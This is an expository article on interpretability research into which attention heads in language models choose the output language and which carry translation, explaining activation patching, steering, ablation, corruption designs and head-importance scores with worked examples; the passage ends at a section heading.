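# Locating the parts of a language model that set the output language and the parts that translate, and whether they can be changed separately

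## Attention heads, interventions and the two things a translation needs

A large language model that translates must write in the requested language and preserve the meaning of the source. It can fail at either one while succeeding at the other. For example, if the model is asked to translate the English sentence "Soon after the outbreak of hostilities, Britain initiated a naval blockade of Germany" into French, there are four possible outcomes.

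| | Output in French | Output in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Right meaning | Peu après l'ouverture des hostilités, la Grande-Bretagne imposa un blocus naval à l'Allemagne. | Poco después de iniciarse las hostilidades, Gran Bretaña impuso un bloqueo naval a Alemania. |
| Wrong meaning | Vrai. ("True.") | Verdadero. ("True", in Spanish.) |

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) got the odd answer "Vrai" for this sentence from Google's Gemma 3 12B when they strengthened only the components they link to the output language. When they strengthened only the components they link to meaning, the model translated some other sentences accurately into Chinese or Spanish, though a few still came out right.

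The two failures can occur separately in the output, so the model may also carry out two separate functions. The table does not prove this, because a single mechanism could fail in two ways. Lasnier and colleagues call the functions target language identification and sentence equivalence, and they look for each in the model's attention heads.

### Inside a language model

A language model predicts how a text continues. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of entries. The model gives every entry a probability of coming next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A translation is produced this way, one token at a time. Nothing outside the model keeps a French translation in French, so at each step the model has to give the French token a higher probability than its Spanish and English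 equivalents.

Nearly all such models are transformers, and research on heads leans on the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of them. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds a new vector to the running total. That running total is the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. In symbols, at a given position,

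h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + … + a(ℓ,J)

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) is the output of a small network that works on each position by itself, and each a(ℓ,j) is the output of one of the layer's J attention heads.

Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. A head compares the current position with each earlier one and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then blends transformed copies of the stream at those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Different parts of a head's parameters determine where it copies from and what it copies. At the end of a prompt full of French sentences, for instance, one head might bring forward the information that the answers so far are French, and another that each answer matches the sentence before it.

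The heads of a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. An experimenter can therefore remove or replace one head's output without changing the other heads in that layer, though the change will affect later layers. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, so one per cent of its heads is about ten. Researchers name a head by its layer and index, as in head 25 of layer 9.

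After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by its unembedding matrix to get a score for each vocabulary entry, then turns the scores into probabilities. A researcher can apply the same matrix to a vector from the middle of the model and see which tokens score highest. This method is called the logit lens, and it shows what the model would predict if no later layer added anything. *What do your logits know?* (2026) traces it to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. Because the stream is a sum, the method also works on a single head's contribution, a use that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as direct logit attribution. If the top tokens for a head's average output are "French" and "Québec", a reasonable guess is that the head carries the output language. A list of tokens that makes no sense proves little, because later layers may respond to features of the vector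 that match no word.

Lasnier and colleagues study base models, which only continue text and haven't had the further training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions. One way to get a translation from a base model is a few-shot prompt, which contains several source sentences with their translations, followed by a new source sentence with the answer left blank. Lasnier and colleagues normally use five such pairs and no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. A zero-shot prompt has no examples. It may include an instruction naming the two languages, or it may contain only the source sentence and a blank answer. The second kind is useful in experiments because nothing in it indicates that a translation is wanted, or in which language. If a French translation appears after a change to the model's internals, the change must have supplied both pieces of information.

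### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a different prompt, saves its internal outputs, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by the saved one, and measures how the prediction changes. The choice of the other prompt determines which components the experiment can find. "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the fact the same and picks out components that deal with the language of the prompt. A search for heads usually pairs a clean prompt with a corrupted one that lacks a single piece of information. Patching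 clean outputs into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer, and patching corrupted outputs into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results, for example when either of two heads can do a job alone. Corrupting one of them then changes nothing, but restoring either one repairs the output.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. Researchers usually compute the vector by averaging a component's output over many prompts that show some behaviour, then add it in a run whose prompt does not ask for that behaviour. They first multiply the vector by an amplification factor. A factor of 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and a factor that is too large ruins the output. Lasnier and colleagues compute an average for each chosen head and add it at that head's own layer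 for every token the model generates. Successful steering shows that the vector is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but not that the model relies on the same route when it follows an ordinary instruction, which ablation tests more directly.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, as zero has no special significance inside a network. Ablation is blunter than patching because a head that carries the output language along with the topic and the punctuation loses all of them together. For this reason, a sound experiment also removes the same number of randomly chosen heads and compares the damage. Backup heads can make an important head look less important than it is, because they contribute little until another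 head is ablated and then compensate for part of the damage, roughly 70 per cent of it in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

### From pruned heads to function vectors

The idea that translation depends mostly on a few attention heads predates today's language models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained separate transformers to translate from English into Russian, German and French. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. In the English–Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence lowered BLEU, a translation score that runs to 100, by only 0.15 points. The heads that stayed open longest tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

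The results of that experiment carry over only in part. The model kept learning as heads were removed, and some surviving heads took over functions from the lost ones, whereas a model under ablation has no chance to adapt. The models in the experiment also had separate sets of heads for the source sentence, for the translation so far, and for connecting the two. Each had a single output language, so no head had to select it. A general language model has one kind of head and many languages to choose from, so it makes sense to ask which of its heads select the output language, but not to ask this of the translation models.

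In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models few-shot prompts for more than 40 simple tasks, such as producing a word's opposite, a country's capital or the French for an English word. They used patching to rank heads by how much each helped to recover the right answer when the examples in the prompt were scrambled. For each task, they then summed the average outputs of the top heads (ten in GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads) to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the stream about a third of the way through the layers raised accuracy on zero-shot prompts, averaged over six tasks, from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the much larger Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples. The vectors also affected ordinary prose: GPT-J continues "The word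 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English–French vector added it continues with "tous les jours".

Todd and colleagues also decoded these vectors into words. The country–capital vector gives Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. The English–French vector gives nonsense, yet it produced the right French word 44.7 per cent of the time. A substitute vector built to match only its hundred top-scoring tokens managed 4.8 per cent, while one that matched its scores across the whole vocabulary reached 42.0 per cent, so the top-scoring tokens do not account for the vector's ability to translate.

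An English–French function vector combines the two requirements of a translation, giving the equivalent and giving it in French. Later researchers examined whether the two can be separated. Lasnier and colleagues studied whole sentences, and *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) studied single words.

### Scoring the two demands

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by counting how many sequences of one to four words it shares with a human reference translation, and it lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Higher is better. A faithful Spanish translation scores close to zero against a French reference because the two share almost no sequences, and an unrelated French sentence also scores close to zero. A low BLEU score therefore doesn't show whether the model used the wrong language or failed to convey the meaning.

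MetricX-24 is a multilingual model of 13 billion parameters that a Google group fine-tuned to predict human ratings of translations (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, *MetricX-24*, 2024). The last stage of training relied mainly on ratings by professionals, who mark each error and its severity, and the model's scores use their scale from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). The training data also include artificial failures. Fluent text in the right language but unrelated to the source, which is the "Vrai" kind of failure, is labelled 25. None of the artificial failures is a good translation into the wrong language. Lasnier and colleagues use the 2024 version, which Google has since followed with the one described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025).

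That gap in the training data could matter, since COMET, a similar learned metric, can give high scores to outputs in the wrong language. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Correct Russian translations of English sentences averaged 0.853. Ukrainian translations of the same sentences, scored as if they were Russian, got 0.797, and Chinese ones 0.536. Fluent but unrelated Russian got 0.463. COMET scores therefore fell far less for a closely related wrong language than for wrong meaning. Zouhar and colleagues advise running a language detector over the outputs and setting the score to zero for any in an unexpected language. MetricX-24 may not behave identically, but its scores for wrong-language outputs need the same care.

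A third measure is therefore needed: language accuracy, the share of outputs that an automatic classifier assigns to the requested language. Lasnier and colleagues use the classifier fastText. Older work on multilingual translation systems, such as *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023), reports the complement, the off-target rate. The classifier is reliable on clean sentences; *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) cites an error margin of 0.81 per cent. It is much weaker on sentences that mix languages. *Improving Multilingual Translation by Representation and Gradient Regularization* (2021) reports a test in which a fifth of the tokens were replaced with tokens from other languages, and fastText flagged only about 4 per cent of the sentences. Language accuracy can therefore understate the harm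 done by an intervention that makes a model switch in and out of French.

### What "separable" can mean

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the two functions are carried out by "distinct, separable sets of heads". "Separable" can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and they offer evidence for three of them.

The weakest form of separation is separate membership, in which the heads that matter most for the output language are mostly different from the heads that matter most for meaning. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 50 heads with 12 in common have an index of 12/88, or about 0.14. The index depends on how many top-ranked heads each list includes. It also doesn't measure how the heads work together, since a head on one list may depend on what a head on the other list added to the residual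 stream in an earlier layer.

A stronger claim is that damage is selective. Removing the target-language heads should spoil the choice of language but leave the meaning intact, and removing the translation heads should do the reverse. Both results are needed. If removing either set ruins both language and meaning, the two functions may still be entangled even if the lists of heads differ. The claim also assumes that each head has a stable function. This is open to doubt, since *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) points to causal studies in which a head's effect depends on the context and on other heads.

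The strongest claim is that the two parts can be freely recombined. Suppose a researcher extracts a vector for meaning from prompts that translate Japanese into English, and a vector for the output language from prompts that translate English into French. If together they make the model translate an English sentence into French, the meaning vector did not need to contain anything about French, and the language vector can be swapped to change the output language. This would come closest to two independent controls. It does not strictly entail the weaker claims, because the same head could add one vector in the Japanese–English prompts and a different one in the English–French prompts, and so appear on both lists.

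Earlier results from Todd and colleagues gave reason to doubt that recombination would work for translation. They built a function vector for "the capital of the last country in the list" by arithmetic on three simpler ones. In GPT-J, this vector got 60 per cent of the answers right, against 32 per cent for a prompt with ten worked examples. A vector built the same way for "the French for the last word in the list" got 6 per cent, against 45 per cent for the worked examples.

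## Finding heads by comparing prompts that differ in one respect

To find the heads that set the output language and the heads that translate, Lasnier and colleagues start from a few-shot prompt whose examples show both the output language and that each answer means the same as its source sentence. They make one altered copy that no longer shows the language and another that no longer shows the match in meaning. They then run the model on an altered copy, replacing one head's output with its output on the original prompt. If this makes the right translation more likely, the head probably carries information that the altered examples lack.

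### Two ways to spoil the examples

The sentences come from FLORES-200, which has the same sentences in more than 200 languages. Lasnier and colleagues shuffle its 997 development sentences and divide them into groups of six, which gives 166 groups for each translation direction. In each group, five sentences appear with their translations as examples, and the sixth is the one to translate. The prompt marks each source sentence with a Q and each translation with an A, and contains no language names or instructions. The 20 directions are English to and from Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof.

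The table shows how three of the five examples might look when the direction is English to French. The sentences are invented.

| English sentence | Answer in the clean prompt | Answer after language corruption | Answer after translation corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at nine. | Le musée ouvre à neuf heures. | El museo abre a las nueve. | Mon frère a perdu ses clés. |
| She bought two tickets. | Elle a acheté deux billets. | Она купила два билета. | Il pleut depuis hier soir. |
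| The river froze in January. | La rivière a gelé en janvier. | 川は一月に凍った。 | Le train part du quai trois. |

For the language corruption, they replace each French answer with a correct translation into another language. The options are French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Russian, excluding the source and target languages of the translation direction being tested. The answers still match their sources in meaning, and the layout and source language are unchanged. The examples no longer give any sign that the next answer should be in French. They also give some misleading signs, since answers in Spanish, Russian and Japanese could make the model more likely to continue in one of those languages.

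For the translation corruption, Lasnier and colleagues replace each French answer with a random French sentence other than the correct one. Every answer is still in French, so the examples still show the output language. The replacement removes the match in meaning, but also everything else that tied an answer to its question, such as a shared topic, the same names and numbers, or a similar length. A head that only kept the answer on the subject of the question would therefore also score well as a translation head. Using French answers on the right subject but with a different meaning would help distinguish such a head from one that translates, but Lasnier and colleagues use only the two corruptions.

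Neither corruption changes the sentence to be translated, and patching can find only heads that respond to a difference between the two prompts. A head that retrieves the meaning of "naval blockade" from that sentence receives the same words in both runs, so restoring its output should change little. A translation head in this sense carries the instruction to give an equivalent sentence. Despite its name, it need not carry any of the sentence's content.

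### Scoring a head

Lasnier and colleagues score each head separately for each corruption, in four steps.

1. Run the model on the clean prompts, record the head's output at the last token, and average it over the prompts.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and note the probability of the correct next token.
3. Run the same corrupted prompt again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.
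4. Take the difference between the two log-probabilities.

In symbols, the score is

Δ = log p(y | c̃, a ← ā) − log p(y | c̃)

where y is the correct token, c̃ the corrupted prompt, a the head's output in the corrupted run and ā its average over clean prompts. Suppose the correct French translation begins with "Peu" and the examples have undergone language corruption. All the numbers below are invented.

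| Run | Probability of "Peu" | Score Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.60 | |
| Corrupted prompt | 0.05 | |
| Corrupted prompt with head A's clean average | 0.20 | log(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 |
| Corrupted prompt with head B's clean average | 0.055 | log(0.055/0.05) = 0.10 |
| Corrupted prompt with head C's clean average | 0.04 | log(0.04/0.05) = −0.22 |

Head A quadruples the probability of the right token. The gap in log probability between the clean and corrupted prompts is log(0.60/0.05), or 2.48, so head A closes a little over half of it. Head B has almost no effect, and head C slightly lowers the probability.

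The procedure inserts an average output over many prompts rather than the output from the matching clean prompt, as Todd and colleagues also did for their function vectors. Averaging removes what is specific to each set of sentences and keeps what the prompts share. For English to French, this includes French answers and the fact that each answer translates its question.

The logarithm affects the ranking. Todd and colleagues scored heads by the plain difference in probability, which for head A would be 0.15. If head A raised the correct token from 0.001 to 0.004 on a second prompt, its log score would again be 1.39, but the plain difference would be only 0.003. An average of plain differences is therefore dominated by prompts where the model already gave the correct token a fairly high probability, while an average of log scores also gives weight to prompts where that probability was very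 low. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that patching results are sensitive to methodological details like this.

Two other limits remain whichever metric is used. If the model needs two heads together, restoring either one alone changes nothing, so a search that tests one head at a time misses both. The inserted output also reflects everything the earlier layers did in the clean run, so a late head that only passes on an earlier head's result can score as high as the earlier head. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss both cases.

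### Choosing a position in the sentence

Studies of single words can score just the next token, because after "Green → Vert, Red → Rouge, Yellow →" it is the answer or most of it. A translated sentence may be thirty tokens long, and the examples hardly affect many of them. Once the model has written "la Grande-", it will continue with "Bretagne" whatever the examples looked like. The partial answer also reveals what the corruption was meant to hide, since after three or four French words the model can infer from its own output that it is writing French. Lasnier and colleagues use the term "token position problem" for the choice of where to patch.

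One earlier solution was to score the whole sentence. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B ten example pairs with mismatched translations. They then inserted each head's average output from correctly matched prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the entire reference translation. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each token has probability 0.8, a ten-token sentence has probability 0.11 and a thirty-token sentence 0.001. Averaging the raw differences in probability therefore mostly reflects short, easy sentences.

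Lasnier and colleagues instead pick one position per sentence, the one at which the clean and corrupted prompts lead to the most different predictions. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the vocabulary, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

summed over all entries v. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and large when Q gives little probability to tokens that P considers likely. The rule is then

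i* = argmax over i of D( P(· | c, y₍<i₎) ‖ P(· | c̃, y₍<i₎) )

where c is the clean prompt, c̃ the corrupted one, and y₍<i₎ the first i tokens of the reference translation. The reference supplies the partial answer in both runs, a technique known as teacher forcing, so the two predictions differ only because of the examples. With the reference in place, one pass through the model yields the predictions at every position, and the rule costs two passes per pair of prompts. The experimenter then appends the tokens before position i* to both prompts and patches there.

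The divergence can be calculated from the invented numbers above by grouping together all tokens other than the right one. At position 0, the model gives "Peu" a probability of 0.60 on the clean prompt and 0.05 on the corrupted one, which leaves 0.40 and 0.95 for all other tokens. The divergence is 0.60 × log(0.60/0.05) + 0.40 × log(0.40/0.95), or about 1.14. After "la Grande-", the model might give "Bretagne" 0.99 on the clean prompt and 0.97 on the corrupted one, for a divergence of about 0.01. The rule would therefore choose position 0 over the later one.

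In principle, the rule can select a poor position, because the divergence compares the two predictions with each other and ignores the reference token. If the human translator made an unusual choice there, the prompts may disagree strongly about tokens that all differ from the reference, and the score then tracks the reference token, which neither prompt favours.

### How much the choices matter

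The choice of position makes little difference to which heads rank highest, at least for English to French in Gemma 3 4B, the case that Lasnier and colleagues examined most closely. They compared their KL rule for choosing the position with patching at position 0, at position 2 and at a random position. Position 0 gives the same top two target-language heads as the KL rule, head 0 of layer 24 and head 7 of layer 17, and largely the same leading translation heads. Position 2 and random positions give similar lists.

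The agreement is easy to explain for the output language, because the first token of a translation usually settles which language it is in. French and English are easy to tell apart this way, but Spanish and Portuguese sentences can open with the same word, such as "para" or "como", so position 0 may reveal less for that pair. Lasnier and colleagues were more surprised that position 0 also works for translation heads. This may be because the corrupted prompt does not favor starting with a word that fits the source sentence, so the first token already depends on whether the model identifies the task as translation.

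Model size matters more. They steered four Gemma 3 models with the heads that each rule found, and compared the quality of the English-to-French translations. The 12B model did about equally well with every rule. The smaller the model, the more the choice of rule mattered. Patching at the first token (position 0) tended to work well in mid-sized models, and at later or random positions in the smallest. The KL rule was competitive at every size. Its main advantage is therefore that the experimenter doesn't have to tune the position for each model. For a large model, patching at the first token would be enough.

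Patching scores are also harder to interpret in small models. In Gemma 3 270M, many heads have sizeable scores, and several have negative ones, especially under translation corruption. Qwen3 0.6B also has heads with negative scores. In larger models the negative scores largely disappear, and a few strongly positive heads remain. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty telling the clean prompt from the corrupted one, particularly when the answers in both are all in the target language. Qwen3 models, which can barely write Swahili, have almost no heads that stand out for English to Swahili. A patching score can't be much larger than the difference between the model's results on the clean and corrupted prompts, so no head can score high if the model translates no better with good examples than with bad ones.

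A milder version of this affects translation into English. The language corruption produces smaller scores there, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to Gemma's mostly English training data. If a model tends to write English, replacing the English answers in the examples with answers in other languages will not fully suppress that tendency, so a target-language head has less to restore.

For English to French in Gemma 3 12B, the search finds essentially the same heads with one worked pair as with five or twenty. With no pairs all scores are low, because the clean and corrupted prompts are then the same text. The single-pair result also bears on the misleading signs in the language corruption. With one pair, the corrupted prompt has no mixture of languages, only a single answer in, say, Spanish, which amounts to a request for Spanish. Since the ranking of heads hardly changes, it doesn't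 seem to matter much whether the corruption leaves the output language unclear or points to a different one.

### Corrupting prompts for single words

Three other groups have used different corruptions, and the heads they find are candidates for different functions. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used prompts that ask for the translation of a single word and include no worked examples. Their prompt for translating "cloud" into Chinese is `English: "cloud" - 中文: "`, which stops at the open quotation mark (中文 means "Chinese"). The corrupted version replaces 中文 with the word "Nothing". They built lists of 115 to 139 words for each of Chinese, German, Russian and French, and kept the prompts that the model translated correctly.

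They also changed the direction and the scope of the patching. Instead of repairing a corrupted run, they damaged a normal one, by inserting a head's output from the "Nothing" prompt into a run on the real prompt. This tests whether the head is necessary. They used a variant called path patching, which counts only part of a head's influence. A head can affect the next token directly, by writing to the residual stream that the model finally reads out, or indirectly, by changing what heads in later layers do. Ordinary patching counts both. Zhang and colleagues freeze all the other attention heads at the values they had on the real prompt and let only the position-by-position networks recompute. The head's effect then reaches the output through the stream and those networks alone. The score is the relative change in the logit, the raw score of the correct token before conversion to a probability:

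δ = (ỹ − y) / y

with y the logit in the normal run and ỹ the logit after patching. They count a head as crucial if the change exceeds 1 per cent in either direction.

Path patching gives some information about the route by which a head affects the output, but it can miss heads that matter. A middle-layer head that signals the output language to later heads would act mainly through those heads, and the freeze blocks that route. Measuring the logit of a single token can also miss heads. A head that lowers the logit of the English word "cloud" makes the Chinese word more likely without changing the Chinese word's logit. The log-probability that Lasnier and colleagues use would capture this effect.

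The larger difficulty is that replacing the label 中文 with "Nothing" removes two pieces of information at once. The label specifies Chinese as the output language, and together with the label "English" it also indicates that a translation is due. A head that responds to the change could therefore serve either function. Some of the other templates that Zhang and colleagues list would separate the two better. "How do you eat 'cloud' in Chinese?" keeps the language and removes the request to translate, while "Translate 'cloud' into Nothing" does roughly the reverse. They sorted heads by whether each attends to the source word, to labels such as 中文, or to neighbouring tokens, and did not use the differences between templates to sort them by function.

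Laiyk and colleagues come closer to isolating one function. Their prompts contain pairs of English and, for example, French words, and they corrupt a prompt by shuffling the French words among the pairs. Every answer is still French, so the corruption breaks only the mapping from question to answer. This is a smaller-scale version of the translation corruption used by Lasnier and colleagues, and the patching is the same except that the score is the plain change in probability. The design can find translation heads but not target-language heads, because both prompts indicate the same output language.

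The effects of the resulting vectors fit this reading, because a vector made from translation out of English into one language raises the probability of correct translations in several languages. In Llama 3.2 3B, the tokens that gained most for "password" included the Spanish "contraseña" and Chinese, Japanese and Czech equivalents. But the evidence on language is not entirely clear, because Laiyk and colleagues score only the first piece of any word that the model splits into several. For "consulate", the pieces that gained most included "cons" and "consul", and "consul" begins both the French "consulat" and the Spanish "consulado".

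Shuffling also leaves some information about the task in the corrupted prompt. A random reordering leaves one item in its original place on average, however long the list, so about one pair in each corrupted prompt is still a correct translation unless the shuffle prevents this. Lasnier and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both explicitly exclude the correct answer. Even when every pair is mismatched, models can evidently work out part of the task from the kinds of words in the prompt. In tests by Todd and colleagues, GPT-J got 39.1 per cent of answers right with shuffled examples, against 5.5 per cent with no examples. Any task information that remains narrows the gap between the clean and corrupted runs and lowers every head's score.

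### Swapping the source sentence

A fourth design changes the one thing that all the others hold fixed. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, use a prompt with two worked examples, labelled with the names of the source and target languages, followed by the sentence to translate. The corrupted prompt is the same except that it has a different sentence to translate. They hold a correct translation r of the original sentence fixed and measure how much the model prefers it after reading the right source:

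M = log π(r | original prompt) − log π(r | swapped prompt)

Here log π(r | prompt) is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in r, computed with teacher forcing. Summing over all the tokens avoids the token-position problem on the output side. Taking the logarithm keeps the contribution of long sentences from shrinking to almost nothing, which happens in the scores of Wang and colleagues. A head's effect is how much M changes when the head's output goes from its value on the swapped prompt to its value on the original prompt.

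Computing this exactly takes a separate run for each head on each example. Brinton and colleagues tested 8 languages in all 56 directions with 100 examples each. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, that would come to some 5.7 million patched runs. They use attribution patching instead, an estimate based on gradients:

effect ≈ ∇M · (z_orig − z_cf)

where z_orig and z_cf are the head's outputs on the original and swapped prompts, and ∇M, the gradient, gives the rate at which M changes as each number in the head's output changes, measured at z_orig. The estimate assumes that M changes at this constant rate all the way from one output to the other. One backward pass gives the gradient for every head at once, and two forward passes give the outputs. The whole experiment then needs about 17,000 passes, some 340 times fewer.

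Attribution patching saves computation, but it can underestimate a head's effect when the model is already confident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the log-odds of the right token are 5 with a head's contribution and 1 without it. Removing the contribution lowers the token's probability from 0.993 to 0.731, which lowers its log-probability by 0.31. The gradient of the log-probability at the starting point is only 0.0067, because the probability is so close to one. Multiplying that gradient by the change of 4 in log-odds gives an estimate of 0.027, about eleven times too small. Attribution patching is a sensible way to shortlist heads, and exact patching can then check the shortlist.

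A head might respond to a swapped prompt only because the sentence changed, so Brinton and colleagues added three controls. In one, the source and target languages are the same, so the right answer is a copy of the source. In the other two, neither prompt contains the source of the fixed answer; one of these controls uses two languages and the other uses one. Across the ten strongest heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the effects on real translation were 5.2 times those in the two-language control. The strongest, head 18 of layer 13, had a mean effect of 1.08 on translation and 0.14 on copying. These heads therefore do more than pass along whatever sentence comes last.

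The design isolates the heads that carry the content of a particular sentence into the translation. It can't find target-language heads, because both prompts name the target language and show two examples of it. It is also poorly suited to finding translation heads in Lasnier and colleagues' sense, because the instruction to translate is equally clear in both prompts. Unfortunately, Brinton and colleagues also call the heads they find translation heads. They patch only at the last token of the prompt, so they miss any computation at earlier positions.

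### What each comparison can show

The designs differ mainly in what the corrupted prompt keeps, and a design cannot find heads for something that it keeps.

| Design | Output language in the corrupted prompt | Request for an equivalent in the corrupted prompt | Source content in the corrupted prompt | Heads it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues, language corruption | Gone | Kept | Kept | Target-language heads |
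| Lasnier and colleagues, translation corruption | Kept | Gone | Kept | Translation heads |
| Wang and colleagues, mismatched sentences | Kept | Mostly gone | Kept | Translation heads |
| Zhang and colleagues, "Nothing" | Gone | Mostly gone | Kept | Neither function on its own |
| Laiyk and colleagues, shuffled words | Kept | Mostly gone | Kept | Translation heads |
| Brinton and colleagues, swapped source | Kept | Kept | Replaced | Heads that carry the sentence's content |

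Brinton and colleagues use the most natural corrupted prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends corrupted prompts that could pass for clean ones, so that the model does not behave oddly just because its input is odd. A prompt with a different sentence to translate meets that standard, but lists of unrelated sentence pairs and words labelled "Nothing" do not, although the individual sentences in Lasnier and colleagues' prompts are all ordinary text.

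There is some evidence that the table describes real heads as well as the logic of the prompts. Lasnier and colleagues ran their procedure for English-to-Chinese translation on Llama 2 7B, the model that both Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had studied. Four of the top five heads that Zhang and colleagues had found were target-language heads, and their eighth was the third-ranked translation head, so the "Nothing" prompt seems to have mixed the two kinds. Three of the top five heads from Wang and colleagues were among the top five translation heads, as expected from the design. However, the head that Zhang and colleagues found most important, head 8 in the last layer, has a score near zero under both corruptions. The two procedures differ in their prompts, whether they use words or sentences, the direction of the patching and the routes they count, and any of these could explain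 the mismatch. No such comparison exists for the heads of Brinton and colleagues, who worked on different models.

The choice of corruption determines which heads rank highest, but those heads can also carry information that the corruption didn't change. Their average outputs over clean English–French prompts include everything they write in those prompts. Todd and colleagues chose their heads using shuffled examples, which keep the output language the same, and their English–French vector still made GPT-J write French. Some of the selected heads presumably carry the output language as well as the mapping, and a low overlap between two lists of heads would not rule this out.

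The heads that Lasnier and colleagues find also come from prompts with examples and no instruction, while most people who want a translation simply ask for one. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends Todd and colleagues' scoring method from worked examples to other kinds of task prompt, and the same could be done for the two functions in translation. Heads found with examples may not work the same way with instructions. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranks heads once by patching and once by how consistently their outputs represent a concept when the prompt's format changes, for example from an open question to multiple choice. Almost no heads are in the top 20 of both lists. Patching from open questions into multiple choice still picked out the heads on the patching list. A head can therefore reliably cause the right answer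 in several formats without representing the concept the same way in each. So a high patching score for a target-language head doesn't show whether its output for "French" looks the same after five examples as it does after an instruction.

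## Finding heads from text in a single language

Besides comparing prompts, researchers can find heads using ordinary text in one language, such as Hindi Wikipedia articles. They measure how much worse the model predicts the text when a head is removed, which requires no translation task or corrupted prompt. A head that matters mainly for Hindi text is a language-specific head. These heads are easy to confuse with target-language heads, especially since researchers call both kinds "language heads".

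### The LAHIS score

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, devised a score for this purpose and named it LAHIS, for Language Attention Head Importance Scores. Like Voita and colleagues, they multiply each head's output by an adjustable gate. A gate of 1 leaves the head alone, a higher gate strengthens it, a gate between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a gate of 0 switches it off. The most direct measure of how much head i matters for language c is

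I(c, i) = E [ L(x; mᵢ = 0) − L(x) ]

where mᵢ is the gate, x is a passage in language c, E is the average over all passages, and L is the model's loss. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the passage, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss rises when the head is off, the model was using the head.

Measuring this directly would take one run through the corpus for every head, and Aya 23 8B, a model that Cohere trained on 23 languages, has 1,024 of them. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the change from a gradient, as Brinton and colleagues do in attribution patching:

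L(mᵢ = 0) − L(mᵢ = 1) ≈ −∂L/∂mᵢ

Here ∂L/∂mᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate, measured with the gate at 1.

The sign of the gradient shows whether the head helps. A negative gradient means that opening the gate further would lower the loss, so switching the head off should raise it. The final score counts only the passages where this is the case:

LAHIS(c, i) = E [ |mᵢ · ∂L(x)/∂mᵢ| · 1(∂L(x)/∂mᵢ < 0) ]

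where 1(·) is one if the condition holds and zero if it does not. The table applies the formula to three heads and four passages, with all gates at 1 and invented gradients.

| Head | Gradient on each passage | Average size of gradient | LAHIS score | Estimated rise in loss without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30, −0.25, −0.35, −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | −0.60, +0.55, −0.60, +0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
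| C | +0.20, +0.10, +0.30, +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

The sign condition removes head C, which does harm on every passage, and halves the score of head B, which would otherwise rank well above head A. But B still ties with A. B helps on two passages and does as much harm on the other two, so removing it should make no difference on average. A high LAHIS score therefore shows only that a head helps a good deal on some text in the language, not that the model predicts the language worse without it. Liu and colleagues test the stronger claim by switching off the top-scoring heads.

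### Language-specific heads

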